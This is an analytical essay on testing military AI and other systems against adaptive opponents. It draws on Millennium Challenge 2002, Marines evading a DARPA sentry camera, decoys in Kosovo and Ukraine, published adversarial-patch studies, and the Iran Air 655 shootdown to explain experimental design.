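Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that US Joint Forces Command ran from July 24 to August 15, 2002, with about 13,500 military personnel. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest US joint experiment up to then. The command wanted to assess *rapid decisive operations*, a concept for winning in weeks the kind of war that had taken months. In the scenario, set in 2007, a rogue general controlled the south of a country on the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played him.

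Van Riper described the exercise from the red side in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He had no access to blue's information, and filters on his staff's workstations hid the true positions of blue units. He knew that blue could intercept radio and telephone traffic, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his control towers used flashing lights to direct aircraft. Exercise officials had assumed that once blue destroyed certain communications sites, the red side would switch to cell phones and satellite links, which blue could intercept. They dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on how Van Riper actually commanded.

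On July 26, he rehearsed an attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, keeping them over land, and noticed no reaction. Early the next morning, a second group of American amphibious ships came through the strait. He decided to strike first with aircraft, ships and missiles.

The usual count is sixteen American warships sunk, but officials at the exercise disagreed on the number. A retired naval officer serving as the exercise's expert judged that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group recorded only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the group reached its count by working backward from the fewest ships that blue needed to continue.

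The simulation had also made the fleet unusually easy to hit. General Kernan, who headed the command, explained at a briefing that September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002) that live ships had to stay in peacetime training lanes near the coast, and that the software moved the simulated fleet to match them. Ships that would normally have stayed beyond the horizon were suddenly within sight of the shore. Operators had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defenses because the defenses were firing at simulated civilian traffic. Van Riper's report mentions another fault, which prevented blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. When the naval expert removed the hits by those missiles, his count of losses fell by only one cruiser, but this did not correct for the fleet's position or the disabled defenses.

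The exercise is therefore poor evidence of how many ships a real enemy would have sunk. It is better evidence that blue's new intelligence process failed, because none of these faults explains why blue's staff didn't expect an attack. Major General Cash, whose office at the command had developed the concepts and planned the experiment, said the staff had "absolutely no idea," although the blue commander sensed something was coming. A July 15 intelligence summary had already linked red's flying practice to a coordinated strike on a valuable American ship.

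From the beginning, red could not start any significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, because the control group lacked the staff to run the simulation around the clock. From July 29, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to his chief of staff. Officials had red turn on its air-defense radars so that blue could find and destroy them. When blue's planners could not gather enough force to take four defended islands, the control group told red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue never located Van Riper's character, so officials scripted the character's position each day until a scheduled raid killed him.

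Kernan said the restrictions were necessary because the exercise used live troops. He had some transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Van Riper wanted to use simulated nerve agent if the blue force invaded. A real commander would have waited for the contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had neither the time nor another training area. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. He judged only two of the four main concepts ready for the next stage of approval, which would be unlikely if the exercise had been rigged to approve them all.

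Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, nevertheless calls the exercise corrupted, and the command itself later acknowledged that its scripting had ensured a blue victory. Refloating the fleet was a sensible way to make more use of the 13,500 people involved, since each restart could have begun a new trial. The scripting did more damage to the evidence, because after July 29 the exercise could still show whether staffs on different bases could plan a landing together, but not whether the landing would have succeeded against an enemy trying to stop it. Van Riper therefore asked that evaluators treat the later results separately. Outsiders had little chance to check his reasons, because the Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for his report and released only part of it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare*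 (2024).

### The Marines and DARPA's sentry system

A much smaller test involved a machine meant to detect people approaching a squad. Paul Scharre describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), drawing on the recollections of DARPA official Phil Root. Engineers spent six days training the system on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, Root invited the Marines to try to touch the machine without being detected.

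All eight Marines evaded the AI security camera, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which recounts the test from the book. Two somersaulted for 300 meters. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. The Marines needed no technical knowledge of the software, though they had spent most of a week watching engineers collect its training data.

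The game lasted a day. The public story comes from one official's memory, and retellings differ on details. For example, WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) describes the Marines somersaulting for 300 yards. The eight successes represent at most six separate attempts, because four of the Marines worked in pairs. The system missed all six, but with so few attempts, its true detection rate for such tricks could be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The story also doesn't include how often the system detected Marines who walked toward it normally that day, so nobody can say how much the tricks helped.

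The Marines showed that people could beat that machine with a box and a tree, which is useful to know before relying on it. Their test did not show how often the machine would fail in service or whether a newer one has the same weakness. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, let alone since.

### Factors, levels and replication

Estimating how often or how badly a system fails requires a planned set of trials. Porter and colleagues describe four steps that apply equally to autonomous and ordinary systems. Testers identify the tasks the system must do, choose outcomes they can measure, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick trials that let them draw conclusions across those conditions. Statisticians call the last two steps *design of experiments*.

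A condition that testers vary deliberately is a *factor*, and its settings are *levels*. A test of the village vehicle might have three factors with two levels each: day or night, street or orchard, and a militia with or without a jammer. That makes eight combinations, so a test with three battles in each has 24 battles. The repeated battles are *replications*, and they show how much the result varies when the testers change nothing. Testers also put the battles in random order. Otherwise the night battles might all come last, when the militia knows the vehicle best.

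Suppose the outcome is the distance at which the vehicle first detects a gunman, and that battles under the same conditions vary with a standard deviation $s$ of 100 meters. The uncertainty in the difference between two averages, its *standard error*, is

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of battles in each condition. With 12 battles in the street and 12 in the orchard, the standard error is 0.41 standard deviations, or 41 meters. The same 24 battles also split 12 and 12 between day and night, and between jammer and no jammer. If testers changed one factor at a time from a common starting point, they would need 48 battles for the same precision.

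*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. If the street really shortens detection distance by 100 meters, 24 battles have about a 65 percent chance of showing it at the usual 5 percent significance level. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes about 34 battles, and detecting a difference of only 50 meters with that same 80 percent chance takes about 128. Combined effects, such as whether the jammer does more harm at night than by day, are harder to detect. Testers have to compare two differences, each based on half the battles, which doubles the standard error to 82 meters.

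Few live tests can include 128 battles, because each battle requires soldiers, vehicles, safety staff and a cleared range. A night battle may also take up the next day.

### What free play costs

Suppose the testers let the militia choose where to fight, and it picks the orchard 20 times and the street 4 times. The standard error of the difference between the two places rises from 0.41 to 0.55 standard deviations. An even split would have given the same precision with about 13 battles instead of 24. The chance of detecting a real 100-meter difference falls from about 65 percent to just over 40 percent. If the militia had never fought in the street, the test could not have compared the two places.

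The lopsided split has some value because it showed the testers that the militia strongly prefers the orchard. They could not have learned this from a balanced plan, and they can ask the militia's members why.

The answer may reveal a more serious problem, which is that the militia chose where to fight based on how well the vehicle was working. Suppose that in both the street and the orchard, the vehicle detects 80 percent of gunmen when its lens is clean and 40 percent when it is dusty. The lens is dusty in half of the 24 battles. The militiamen can see the dust, and they come out into the street when they think the vehicle is detecting poorly. Ten of the 12 battles with a dusty lens take place in the street, and ten of the 12 with a clean lens take place in the orchard.

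The average detection rate is then 47 percent in the street and 73 percent in the orchard. An analyst who looked only at location would conclude that the vehicle has trouble in streets. Engineers might then spend a year improving its software for doorways and shop windows, although the vehicle actually needed a wiper. This time the battles were split evenly, 12 and 12, so unequal numbers did not cause the error, and a thousand more battles would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

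Any success rate estimated from Millennium Challenge has a similar problem. Kernan recalled that Van Riper attacked at about the time the simulated ships appeared close to shore. A capable enemy would choose that moment, when the fleet was most vulnerable, but the result is weak evidence of how the fleet would have done on an ordinary day.

### Combining free play with a controlled test

One remedy is to control the mission but not the tactics. The testers fix the place, the time, the size and equipment of each force, and each side's objective. Within those limits, the militiamen can hide, bluff, hold their fire or retreat as they like. If a random draw decides whether they defend the street or the orchard, the battles again split 12 and 12, and dust on the lens no longer affects where a battle takes place.

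Cash described the Army's National Training Center, which he had once commanded, in similar terms. Individual soldiers in its opposing force act freely, but their commander has to create particular conditions for the unit in training. Under such constraints, testers don't see where the militia would have chosen to fight. They also have to keep the schedule from the red force. Kernan complained that Van Riper knew exactly when blue would have to do certain things. Few real enemies have the advantage of knowing which day a landing must happen.

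Testers can also record the tactics and conditions of each battle and include them in the analysis as *covariates*. If they note whether the lens was dusty, an analyst can compare battles with the same lens condition, which removes the false difference between street and orchard. This works only for factors that somebody recorded, and the militia might be responding to a whining motor that the test staff stopped noticing on the first morning. Porter and colleagues recommend building a data recorder into the autonomous system, which would help with the lens and the motor, though observers would still have to track what the militia does.

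Adjusting for the enemy's tactics can obscure the effect testers want to measure. Suppose an infantry patrol fights 12 battles with the vehicle and 12 without it. The militiamen hide when they hear the vehicle, so they hide in nine of the battles with it but only three of those without it. The patrol finds 30 percent of them when they hide and 80 percent when they don't, with or without the vehicle. Overall, it finds about 43 percent with the vehicle and 68 percent without. An analyst who adjusted for hiding would report that the vehicle made no difference, even though it reduced the share of militiamen found by 25 percentage points by warning them. Testers should therefore report the overall comparison first and then use the record of tactics to explain it.

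Pairing battles is another way to get more from the same number. For every battle with the vehicle, the patrol fights one without it, with the same mission, place, hour and opponents. Subtracting one result from the other removes whatever the two battles have in common, such as a red squad that is unusually good at hiding. If the correlation between the paired results is 0.5, the standard error for 12 pairs is

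$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.5)}{12}} = 0.29\,s$$

instead of 0.41 $s$, which is as good as 48 unpaired battles. The opponents do remember the first battle when they fight the second. The testers can flip a coin to decide whether the vehicle takes part in the first or second battle of each pair, so that the red force's growing experience doesn't consistently favor either side. But if the militia learns something in a battle with the vehicle that it couldn't have learned without it, the coin does not fully solve the problem.

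None of these plans gives the red force complete freedom, so testers have good reason to add a free-play phase after the scheduled battles. By then, the militiamen have fought the vehicle many times and have probably thought of things they weren't allowed to try. The testers could let them choose the place, hour and plan for another six battles, within safety rules and with equipment the real militia could obtain. If the players have a one-in-four chance of exposing a particular weakness in each battle, they have about an 82 percent chance of exposing it at least once in six.

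Testers should leave the results of those six battles out of the average, because the militia will have picked the conditions that suit it best. The battles are mainly useful for finding tactics to study in further controlled trials. If the militia wins by crawling along a drainage ditch, the testers can randomly assign later battles to an approach along the ditch or over open ground, and measure how much the ditch helps.

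Millennium Challenge put the free battle before the live landings that the command had to complete. Van Riper struck within days of the start, and officials then took away his freedom of action to keep the landings on schedule. If they had held the landings first and the free battle last, they might have kept both, although blue's staff would by then have been more alert to a surprise. Kernan preferred simulation for testing concepts because operators can stop it, reset it and run it again.

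Porter and colleagues want testers to continue after the first defeat. They recommend measuring how quickly opponents find a way to exploit a system and how quickly its makers can counter it. Suppose the militia needs two days to find a new weakness after each repair, and the engineers need 21 days to fix it. The vehicle would then be free of known weaknesses for only two days in every 23. A test that ended after the first successful repair would not show this.

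Some systems are too dangerous to test against a human red force. For these, Porter and colleagues suggest approving the least risky functions first and letting the system use them under supervision while it records what it would have done with the riskier ones. The village vehicle could accompany a patrol as an unarmed scout and record each person it would have shot at. This would expose it to the inventiveness of real opponents without endangering them. It would reveal less about how they adapt, because the militiamen would not have any shots to react to.

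### Human opponents and recent military robots

Tabletop games are a cheaper way to pit human opponents against robots, though all the equipment is imaginary. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial wargame so that an American company with robotic combat vehicles could fight a Russian company. Remotely operated vehicles had disadvantages compared with both fully autonomous and crewed ones, which opponents easily exploited. Players used robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait.

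The researchers wrote the vehicles' vulnerability to jamming and other countermeasures into the rules, so the game could not test whether a real jammer would work as well. They also ran only two games, one with the AI-enabled equipment and one without, so nobody can separate the effect of the equipment from luck or from what players learned in the first game. The discussions during play were probably more valuable than the results. Players on both sides talked through what the machines could and couldn't do and changed how they used them. This gave engineers a list of limitations to fix before commanders would accept such vehicles.

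In live exercises, equipment may fail before the enemy has tried any clever tactics. The Azerbaijani news site Minval, summarizing a 2026 report in the *Wall Street Journal*, describes ten days of mock combat at Fort Irwin, California, during the Army's Project Convergence exercise. Temperatures came close to 43 degrees Celsius. Servers overheated, batteries ran down and would not recharge, and soldiers wrapped antennas in shirts soaked in ice water. Strong winds carried some drones behind ridges, where they lost contact. AI tools considerably sped up the analysis of intelligence and selection of targets, but the drones were not fully autonomous.

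Heat and wind caused the failures that Minval describes, but an opponent with free play could have exploited them. To save their batteries, soldiers flew the drones only at certain times and for no more than half their maximum endurance. A red force that could hear the drones could have stayed under cover until they landed and then moved. The number of red soldiers the drones found would then have depended on the batteries as much as the cameras, and testers would have needed to record when each drone was in the air to separate the two effects.

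## Camouflage and decoys in war and in field trials

After an exercise, the red force can tell the testers where it hid and which of its guns were fake. A real enemy seldom reveals this, so people who study deception in war have to rely on wreckage, video and the claims of both sides. NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo left plenty of all three, and investigators reached the bombed sites within weeks after the fighting ended.

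### Counting tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days while Serbian forces were driving Albanians out of Kosovo. When the bombing ended, the alliance said it had hit 110 tanks. In July, a NATO team of 35 visited 429 locations and interviewed witnesses. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives the team's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns (artillery pieces mounted on vehicles):

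| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found at the site | 26 |
| No wreck, but other sources supported the report | 67 |
| Repeat report of the same hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

NATO counted the first two groups, 93 strikes in all, as successful. The 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, according to a British government answer in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament. NATO claimed 153 successful strikes on armored personnel carriers and had found 12 wrecks.

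NATO said that armies tow damaged vehicles away for repair or spare parts, but others doubted this explanation. In May 2000, The Independent's *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* reported that an internal US Air Force document listed only 58 accurate strikes, against 744 that NATO had called confirmed. *Newsweek* had obtained the document, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* describes as a working draft. Air & Space Forces Magazine also printed a reply in which *Newsweek* said that NATO's team had made a case for only 77 tank hits and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes it had first logged as multiple hits.

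The Serbian figures also conflict with one another. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* reports that the Serbian commander admitted losing seven tanks, while *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) reports that he admitted losing 13. Yugoslavia declared nine fewer tanks in 2000 than in 1999 under a regional arms control agreement, but those figures were self-reported, and armies also lose and gain tanks for reasons other than combat.

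The decoys included a fake bridge and tanks built from logs. Decoys drew 5 percent of the reported strikes if none of the 60 unconfirmed strikes hit one, and 38 percent if all 60 did. Even 38 percent could be too low, because NATO could accept a pilot's report if a single other source, such as the cockpit video, supported it. A dummy good enough to fool the pilot might well look real on the video too, in which case both sources would be wrong.

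### Why pilots bombed things they suspected were fake

Haun flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft. He stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid ground fire and searched with binoculars. From that height, he found it hard to tell a decoy from a real vehicle. Pilots often struck whatever they found without trying to tell the difference, and if the target vanished when the bomb hit, it had probably been a decoy.

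This policy was reasonable while bombs were plentiful and targets rare. If destroying a real tank is worth ten bombs, a pilot should bomb anything with a better than one-in-ten chance of being real. A drone that carries two missiles should attack only when the odds are much better. An attack on a dummy therefore doesn't prove that the dummy fooled anyone. To find out whether a dummy fooled the village vehicle, testers would need to record how confident its software was as well as what it attacked.

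In 2010, Haun revisited six of the sites he had bombed. Witnesses confirmed his reports where he had seen the target directly. The exception was a barn, where he had believed for more than a decade that his attack had succeeded. Intelligence had placed Serbian tanks in the village, and muddy tracks led to the barn from freshly dug earth banks of the kind used to shelter tanks. The strike produced the same odd yellowish-green smoke as one the day before, which seemed to confirm the hit. Serbian tanks had used the barn, but they had left the day before the attack, and the farmer had moved in his tractor, his car and 60 sheep.

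Nobody had set out to deceive Haun. Software that learns to associate tracks and earth banks with tanks could make the same mistake, and a test would not expose it if every set of tracks led to a tank. Haun learned less about decoys on his visits, because unexploded bombs kept him out of the areas where the Serbs had put many of their decoys.

### Wooden launchers and foam drones

In Ukraine, the best-known decoys are wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. The Kyiv Independent (2022), summarizing a *Washington Post* story, reported that the copies drew at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles in their first few weeks. The source was an anonymous Ukrainian official, who had an obvious interest in reporting success. Russia's own claims lend the account some support. An American diplomat quoted in Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick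 to deceive Russian drones* said that Russia had claimed to disable more HIMARS than Ukraine had received, while the Pentagon said all 16 were still working. Russia's count must have included decoys, missed strikes or invented ones.

Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) puts the price of a Kalibr missile at $6.5 million, so ten missiles would have cost $65 million. It also describes a Ukrainian volunteer whose team sent about 200 dummy antitank missile launchers to the front, at the request of individual units and without military oversight. The team then began copying a 14-meter howitzer. Ukraine's General Staff declined to comment on decoys. Kyiv Post describes a manufacturer that sells inflatable copies of more than 30 types of vehicle.

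The best numbers are for aerial decoys, the unarmed drones that Russia sends along with its armed Shahed drones so that Ukrainian air defenses have to deal with both. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and 2,066, about 40 percent, were decoys. According to Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, some decoys are made of foam and others of wood, and a radar-reflecting lens makes them look much like a Shahed. Each costs less than $10,000, whereas a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand.

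Ukraine reduced that advantage without having to tell the two apart. It built interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, Maurin writes, so little money is lost when one shoots down a decoy. A test that scored only how well a defense recognizes decoys would not measure the benefit of this solution.

Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has a stake in their reputation. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench that his unit was no longer sure it held. Two minutes later, a drone overhead showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench. His unit learned from this that the Russians had been listening and already held the position. Deceivers rarely get such direct confirmation. Maurin says he has not observed a similar effect on automated target recognition and is only proposing it.

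### Painted trucks and software that looks for trucks

The software in such drones compares camera images with examples that developers loaded beforehand, as the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. Ukraine uses the American-made Hornet, which costs a few thousand dollars, to hunt Russian trucks far behind the front. An operator can choose an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it without further help. Some experts think the Hornet can also find and strike targets by itself, but Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defense technology initiative, says a human authorizes every strike.

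In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian trucks painted with black and white stripes. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy said in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that patterns absent from a drone's training images would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin thought the paint might work better than many people realize, but not for long, because developers could retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. Ukrainian experts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* saw practically no point in the stripes, because the "dazzle" paint of the First World War targeted optical rangefinders.

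Striped paint does nothing against a thermal camera, and it makes a truck easier for a person to see, as Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) points out. Suppose the software detects 80 percent of plain trucks and 40 percent of striped ones, while an operator watching the same video detects 50 percent of plain trucks and 70 percent of striped ones. If their misses are independent, together they detect 90 percent of plain trucks and 82 percent of striped ones. A laboratory that tested the software alone would report a serious weakness because the stripes halve its detection rate, even though they lower the combined rate by only 8 percentage points.

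None of the experts had data on striped trucks. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a *Telegraph* story, says that a monitoring group located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, before the stripes became known. Even a comparable list for July would not show whether the stripes work without an estimate of how many trucks on the road had them. Ten striped trucks among 130 hit would suggest that the paint works if half the trucks on the road were striped, but that it has no effect if one in 13 was.

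Even good records from 1918 leave it unclear whether dazzle paint protected ships. According to Fast Company, the British Admiralty found that submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47 percent of their sailings and plain ships on 1.12 percent. But of the ships that torpedoes hit, 43 percent of the painted ones sank, compared with 54 percent of the plain ones. The paint may have attracted submarines and spoiled their aim, or the painted ships may have sailed more dangerous routes. Fast Company finds clearer evidence in American data, in which 78 plain merchant ships sank and only 18 painted ones. I find these figures less useful than the British ones because they don't include how many ships of each kind were at sea.

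### How quickly each side adapts

Haun, a pilot who flew over Kosovo from the end of March to early June, says that the same tactics rarely worked there for more than a few days. Serbian troops started moving at night, under cloud or in civilian vehicles. This is one pilot's impression, but he saw the changes himself.

Public evidence gives rougher intervals for the trucks. Ukraine stepped up its attacks on the supply roads in May 2026, and the stripes appeared in June. Soon afterward, a truck appeared with a swirling pattern instead. The Russians also posted gun crews on pickup trucks along the roads, but this didn't protect the convoys well enough. By November they were setting out fake crews of uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. UNN adds that no reliable data exist on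 whether the mannequins work.

These dates record when somebody published a photograph, which may be weeks after a tactic began. They do not show how long it took to get from the first striped truck to software that recognizes striped trucks, which is the interval testers most need. Brave1 told RFE/RL that its side adapts continuously, but declined to give specifics. Some weaknesses may last much longer than a few weeks. Photographs of Russian aircraft with tires on their wings appeared in 2023, and the following year the chief technology officer of US Central Command still cited them as an example of something difficult for many computer vision models.

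An enemy can adapt faster if it captures the software. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted, still readable object-recognition code in a drone's wreckage. In Casper and colleagues' football experiments, attackers adapted faster when they had inside access to their target. If the militia is likely to capture a vehicle, the red force should therefore get a copy of the vehicle's software at some point.

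Much of what happened in both wars will never be recorded. A tank that nobody spots does not appear in a strike report, and a dummy that fools both the pilot and the analyst is counted as a destroyed tank. Decoys that fail are easier to document. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* could describe a dummy launcher in December 2026 because Ukrainian drone operators had recognized it as one. Anyone who judged Russian decoys by such videos would conclude that they were poor.

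### Printed patterns outside the computer

Researchers can photograph the same object with and without a disguise, a comparison that combat records lack. Most of the well-known experiments are several years old and used civilian objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Image-classification software misclassified it as a speed limit sign in every still photograph, including those taken from as far as 40 feet and those taken at close range from up to 60 degrees to one side. It made the same error in about 85 percent of frames in video from a moving car.

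That software received pictures already cropped to the sign. A detector has the harder job of first finding the object in the whole scene, but it can also be harder to fool. In *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported that early versions of these signs had not fooled two common detectors. They argued that cropping and resizing the pictures had removed most of the effect of distance and angle.

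Later patterns did fool detectors, though less often in physical tests than in digital ones. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (Xu et al., 2020) describes a printed shirt pattern designed to allow for the way cloth wrinkles as people move. The pattern succeeded 74 percent of the time when added to images digitally and 57 percent when people wore it. An earlier printed pattern succeeded only 18 percent of the time in the physical test.

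Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) came closest to a drone's view in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They placed printed patterns in a desert and photographed them from above. They found the detectors far harder to fool than in earlier experiments and concluded that people may have overstated the real-world threat.

Distance explains part of this. A truck that is 100 pixels long in a picture taken from 200 meters is 25 pixels long from 800 meters, and a stripe 8 pixels wide shrinks to 2. A result at one range can therefore be badly wrong at another, in either direction, because distance makes both the stripes and the truck harder to recognize. These patterns also came from computer searches for ways to fool particular software, whereas crews paint their stripes by eye. If the crews' stripes work, it is probably for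 the reason Humphreys gives, that the software has never seen anything like them.

### Dummies in the village

A team that wants to meet the evasion requirement in the Pentagon's AI manual could start by giving the militia dummy gun positions. The number of dummies will strongly affect the score. Suppose the vehicle attacks 90 percent of real positions and 30 percent of dummies. With ten real positions and two dummies, about 94 percent of its attacks are on real positions, but with 20 dummies the share falls to 60 percent.

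I know of no published ratio of dummy to real ground positions. The December 2025 ratio of two decoys for every three armed drones is a starting point for air defense, but not for villages. The team should try several ratios and, as with the residents' behaviors, report the results for real positions and dummies separately.

A test score has to count both missed real positions and shots wasted on dummies, because engineers can easily reduce one by increasing the other. Suppose they make the vehicle more cautious, so that it attacks only 60 percent of real positions and 5 percent of dummies. With ample ammunition against ten real positions and 20 dummies, the original vehicle destroys nine real positions and the cautious one destroys six. If each has only six shots and meets real positions and dummies in random order, the original destroys between three and four real positions on average and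 the cautious one about five. The cautious vehicle would always do better on a score that counted only wasted shots, and a vehicle that never fired would do best.

A decoy's placement also affects what a trial can measure. The dummy launcher in the Defense Express story was part of a pattern of Russian troops putting visible dummies near real weapons that they had hidden much better. A dummy alone in a field tests whether the vehicle recognizes a dummy. To test whether the dummy protects a real launcher, the team has to hide one nearby and compare how often the vehicle finds it with and without the dummy.

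The people who score the battles shouldn't know which positions are dummies. One group can set out the dummies and keep a sealed list of their locations, while another judges hits from the vehicle's video and from pictures taken afterward. Comparing the scores with the list then shows how often the scorers counted a dummy, such as a heap of logs, as a destroyed gun. NATO's investigators had no way to measure this error in Kosovo.

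The dummies also have to change between trials, or the engineers will train the vehicle to recognize that set. The people playing the militia could build their own from materials a real militia could get, as the Ukrainian volunteers did. To test paint and coverings, the team can drive the same truck along the same road, once plain and once disguised, at several ranges and angles and with the operator at the controls. If the engineers then retrain the vehicle, the team should record how many days that took and run the plain trucks and real guns again, since software that has learned to ignore dummies may also ignore some real targets.

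## Civil and friendly aircraft in air-defense tests

An air-defense crew must not fire on most of the aircraft it sees. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot missile batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. In live tests, enemy targets tend to outnumber friendly and civil aircraft, because testers need drones to represent the enemy and safety officers have to keep other aircraft away from the missiles.

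Crews tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft partly by how the aircraft fly and partly by *identification friend or foe* (IFF). Equipment on a ship or missile battery sends a coded radio signal, and a *transponder* on the aircraft replies. Airliners and military aircraft can both reply in Mode 3, with a four-digit code that air traffic controllers assign. Mode 2 is for military aircraft, and Mode 4 was the encrypted mode that coalition aircraft used in 2003. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, or the equipment that sent the signal may be faulty.

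### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late. It climbed steadily inside its 20-mile-wide airway, transmitting an ordinary Mode 3 code, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, seven minutes after takeoff.

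The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. Bandar Abbas was both a civil and a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. An operator had set the ship's IFF equipment to the distance of the airfield, and the setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. He received a single Mode 2 reply, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground through *ducting*, in which layers of air trap radio waves near the surface and carry them unusually far.

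Another operator then kept announcing that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his own console. The commanders' large screens could not show altitude. The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his two guns out of action, and he had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within about ten miles.

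The aircraft's speed would not have shown whether it was an F-14 or an airliner, because Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and the Airbus was flying at about 380. The captain thought it suspicious that the aircraft was 3 or 4 miles from the center of the airway, because he believed airliners tried to stay on the centerline.

A test would probably have needed four conditions to expose this fault: a late airliner, departure from a shared airfield, a stray military signal and a crew busy with another fight. If each condition can be present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and a fault that requires all four will appear in only one. Testers who try a quiet sky and then each condition on its own will run five combinations and miss it.

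They would also have needed an accurate account of the accident. Officials first said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its usual corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. A scenario based on that account would have tested whether crews could shoot down an attacker.

Eighteen air routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control center in one week that July. There had been a warning on June 8, when the USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft.

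### What auditors said about Aegis

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and missile system that can track many targets at once. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had questioned Aegis testing for years. *Opportunities for Improving Management of the Navy's Aegis Cruiser Program* (1981) reported that Navy officials were confident in the system because of live tracking and simulator-assisted tests, though nobody would operate a complete system until the first ship was launched. *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983) found that the Navy had commissioned that ship without adequately completing operational tests of Aegis. In another review, GAO warned that Aegis and Patriot would enter service without fully demonstrating their capabilities in representative combat conditions, because testers lacked threat simulators and aerial targets.

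The most detailed criticism, GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), appeared 23 days after the shootdown, although the auditors had finished their fieldwork in March. They found that crews in the sea tests could work out the general direction, timing and type of each attack. Notices gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours and listed the aircraft that would launch the drones. Safety rules and the shape of the range limited the drones to one sector, and Navy testers told the auditors that it took no "mental magician" to know where they would come from. Before each jamming test, aircraft dropped chaff, strips that confuse radar, and left the immediate area.

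A crew in such a test could assume that anything that appeared in the expected sector at about the expected time was a target, and would usually be right. A crew that made the same assumption in the Gulf could shoot down an airliner.

Navy testers answered that warning the crew made no difference, since Aegis could operate automatically. The Vincennes case is strong evidence against this answer, because the ship's radar data were accurate and people misread or misreported them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. A test of the automatic mode would therefore not have covered how people read and reported the data, which is what failed on the Vincennes.

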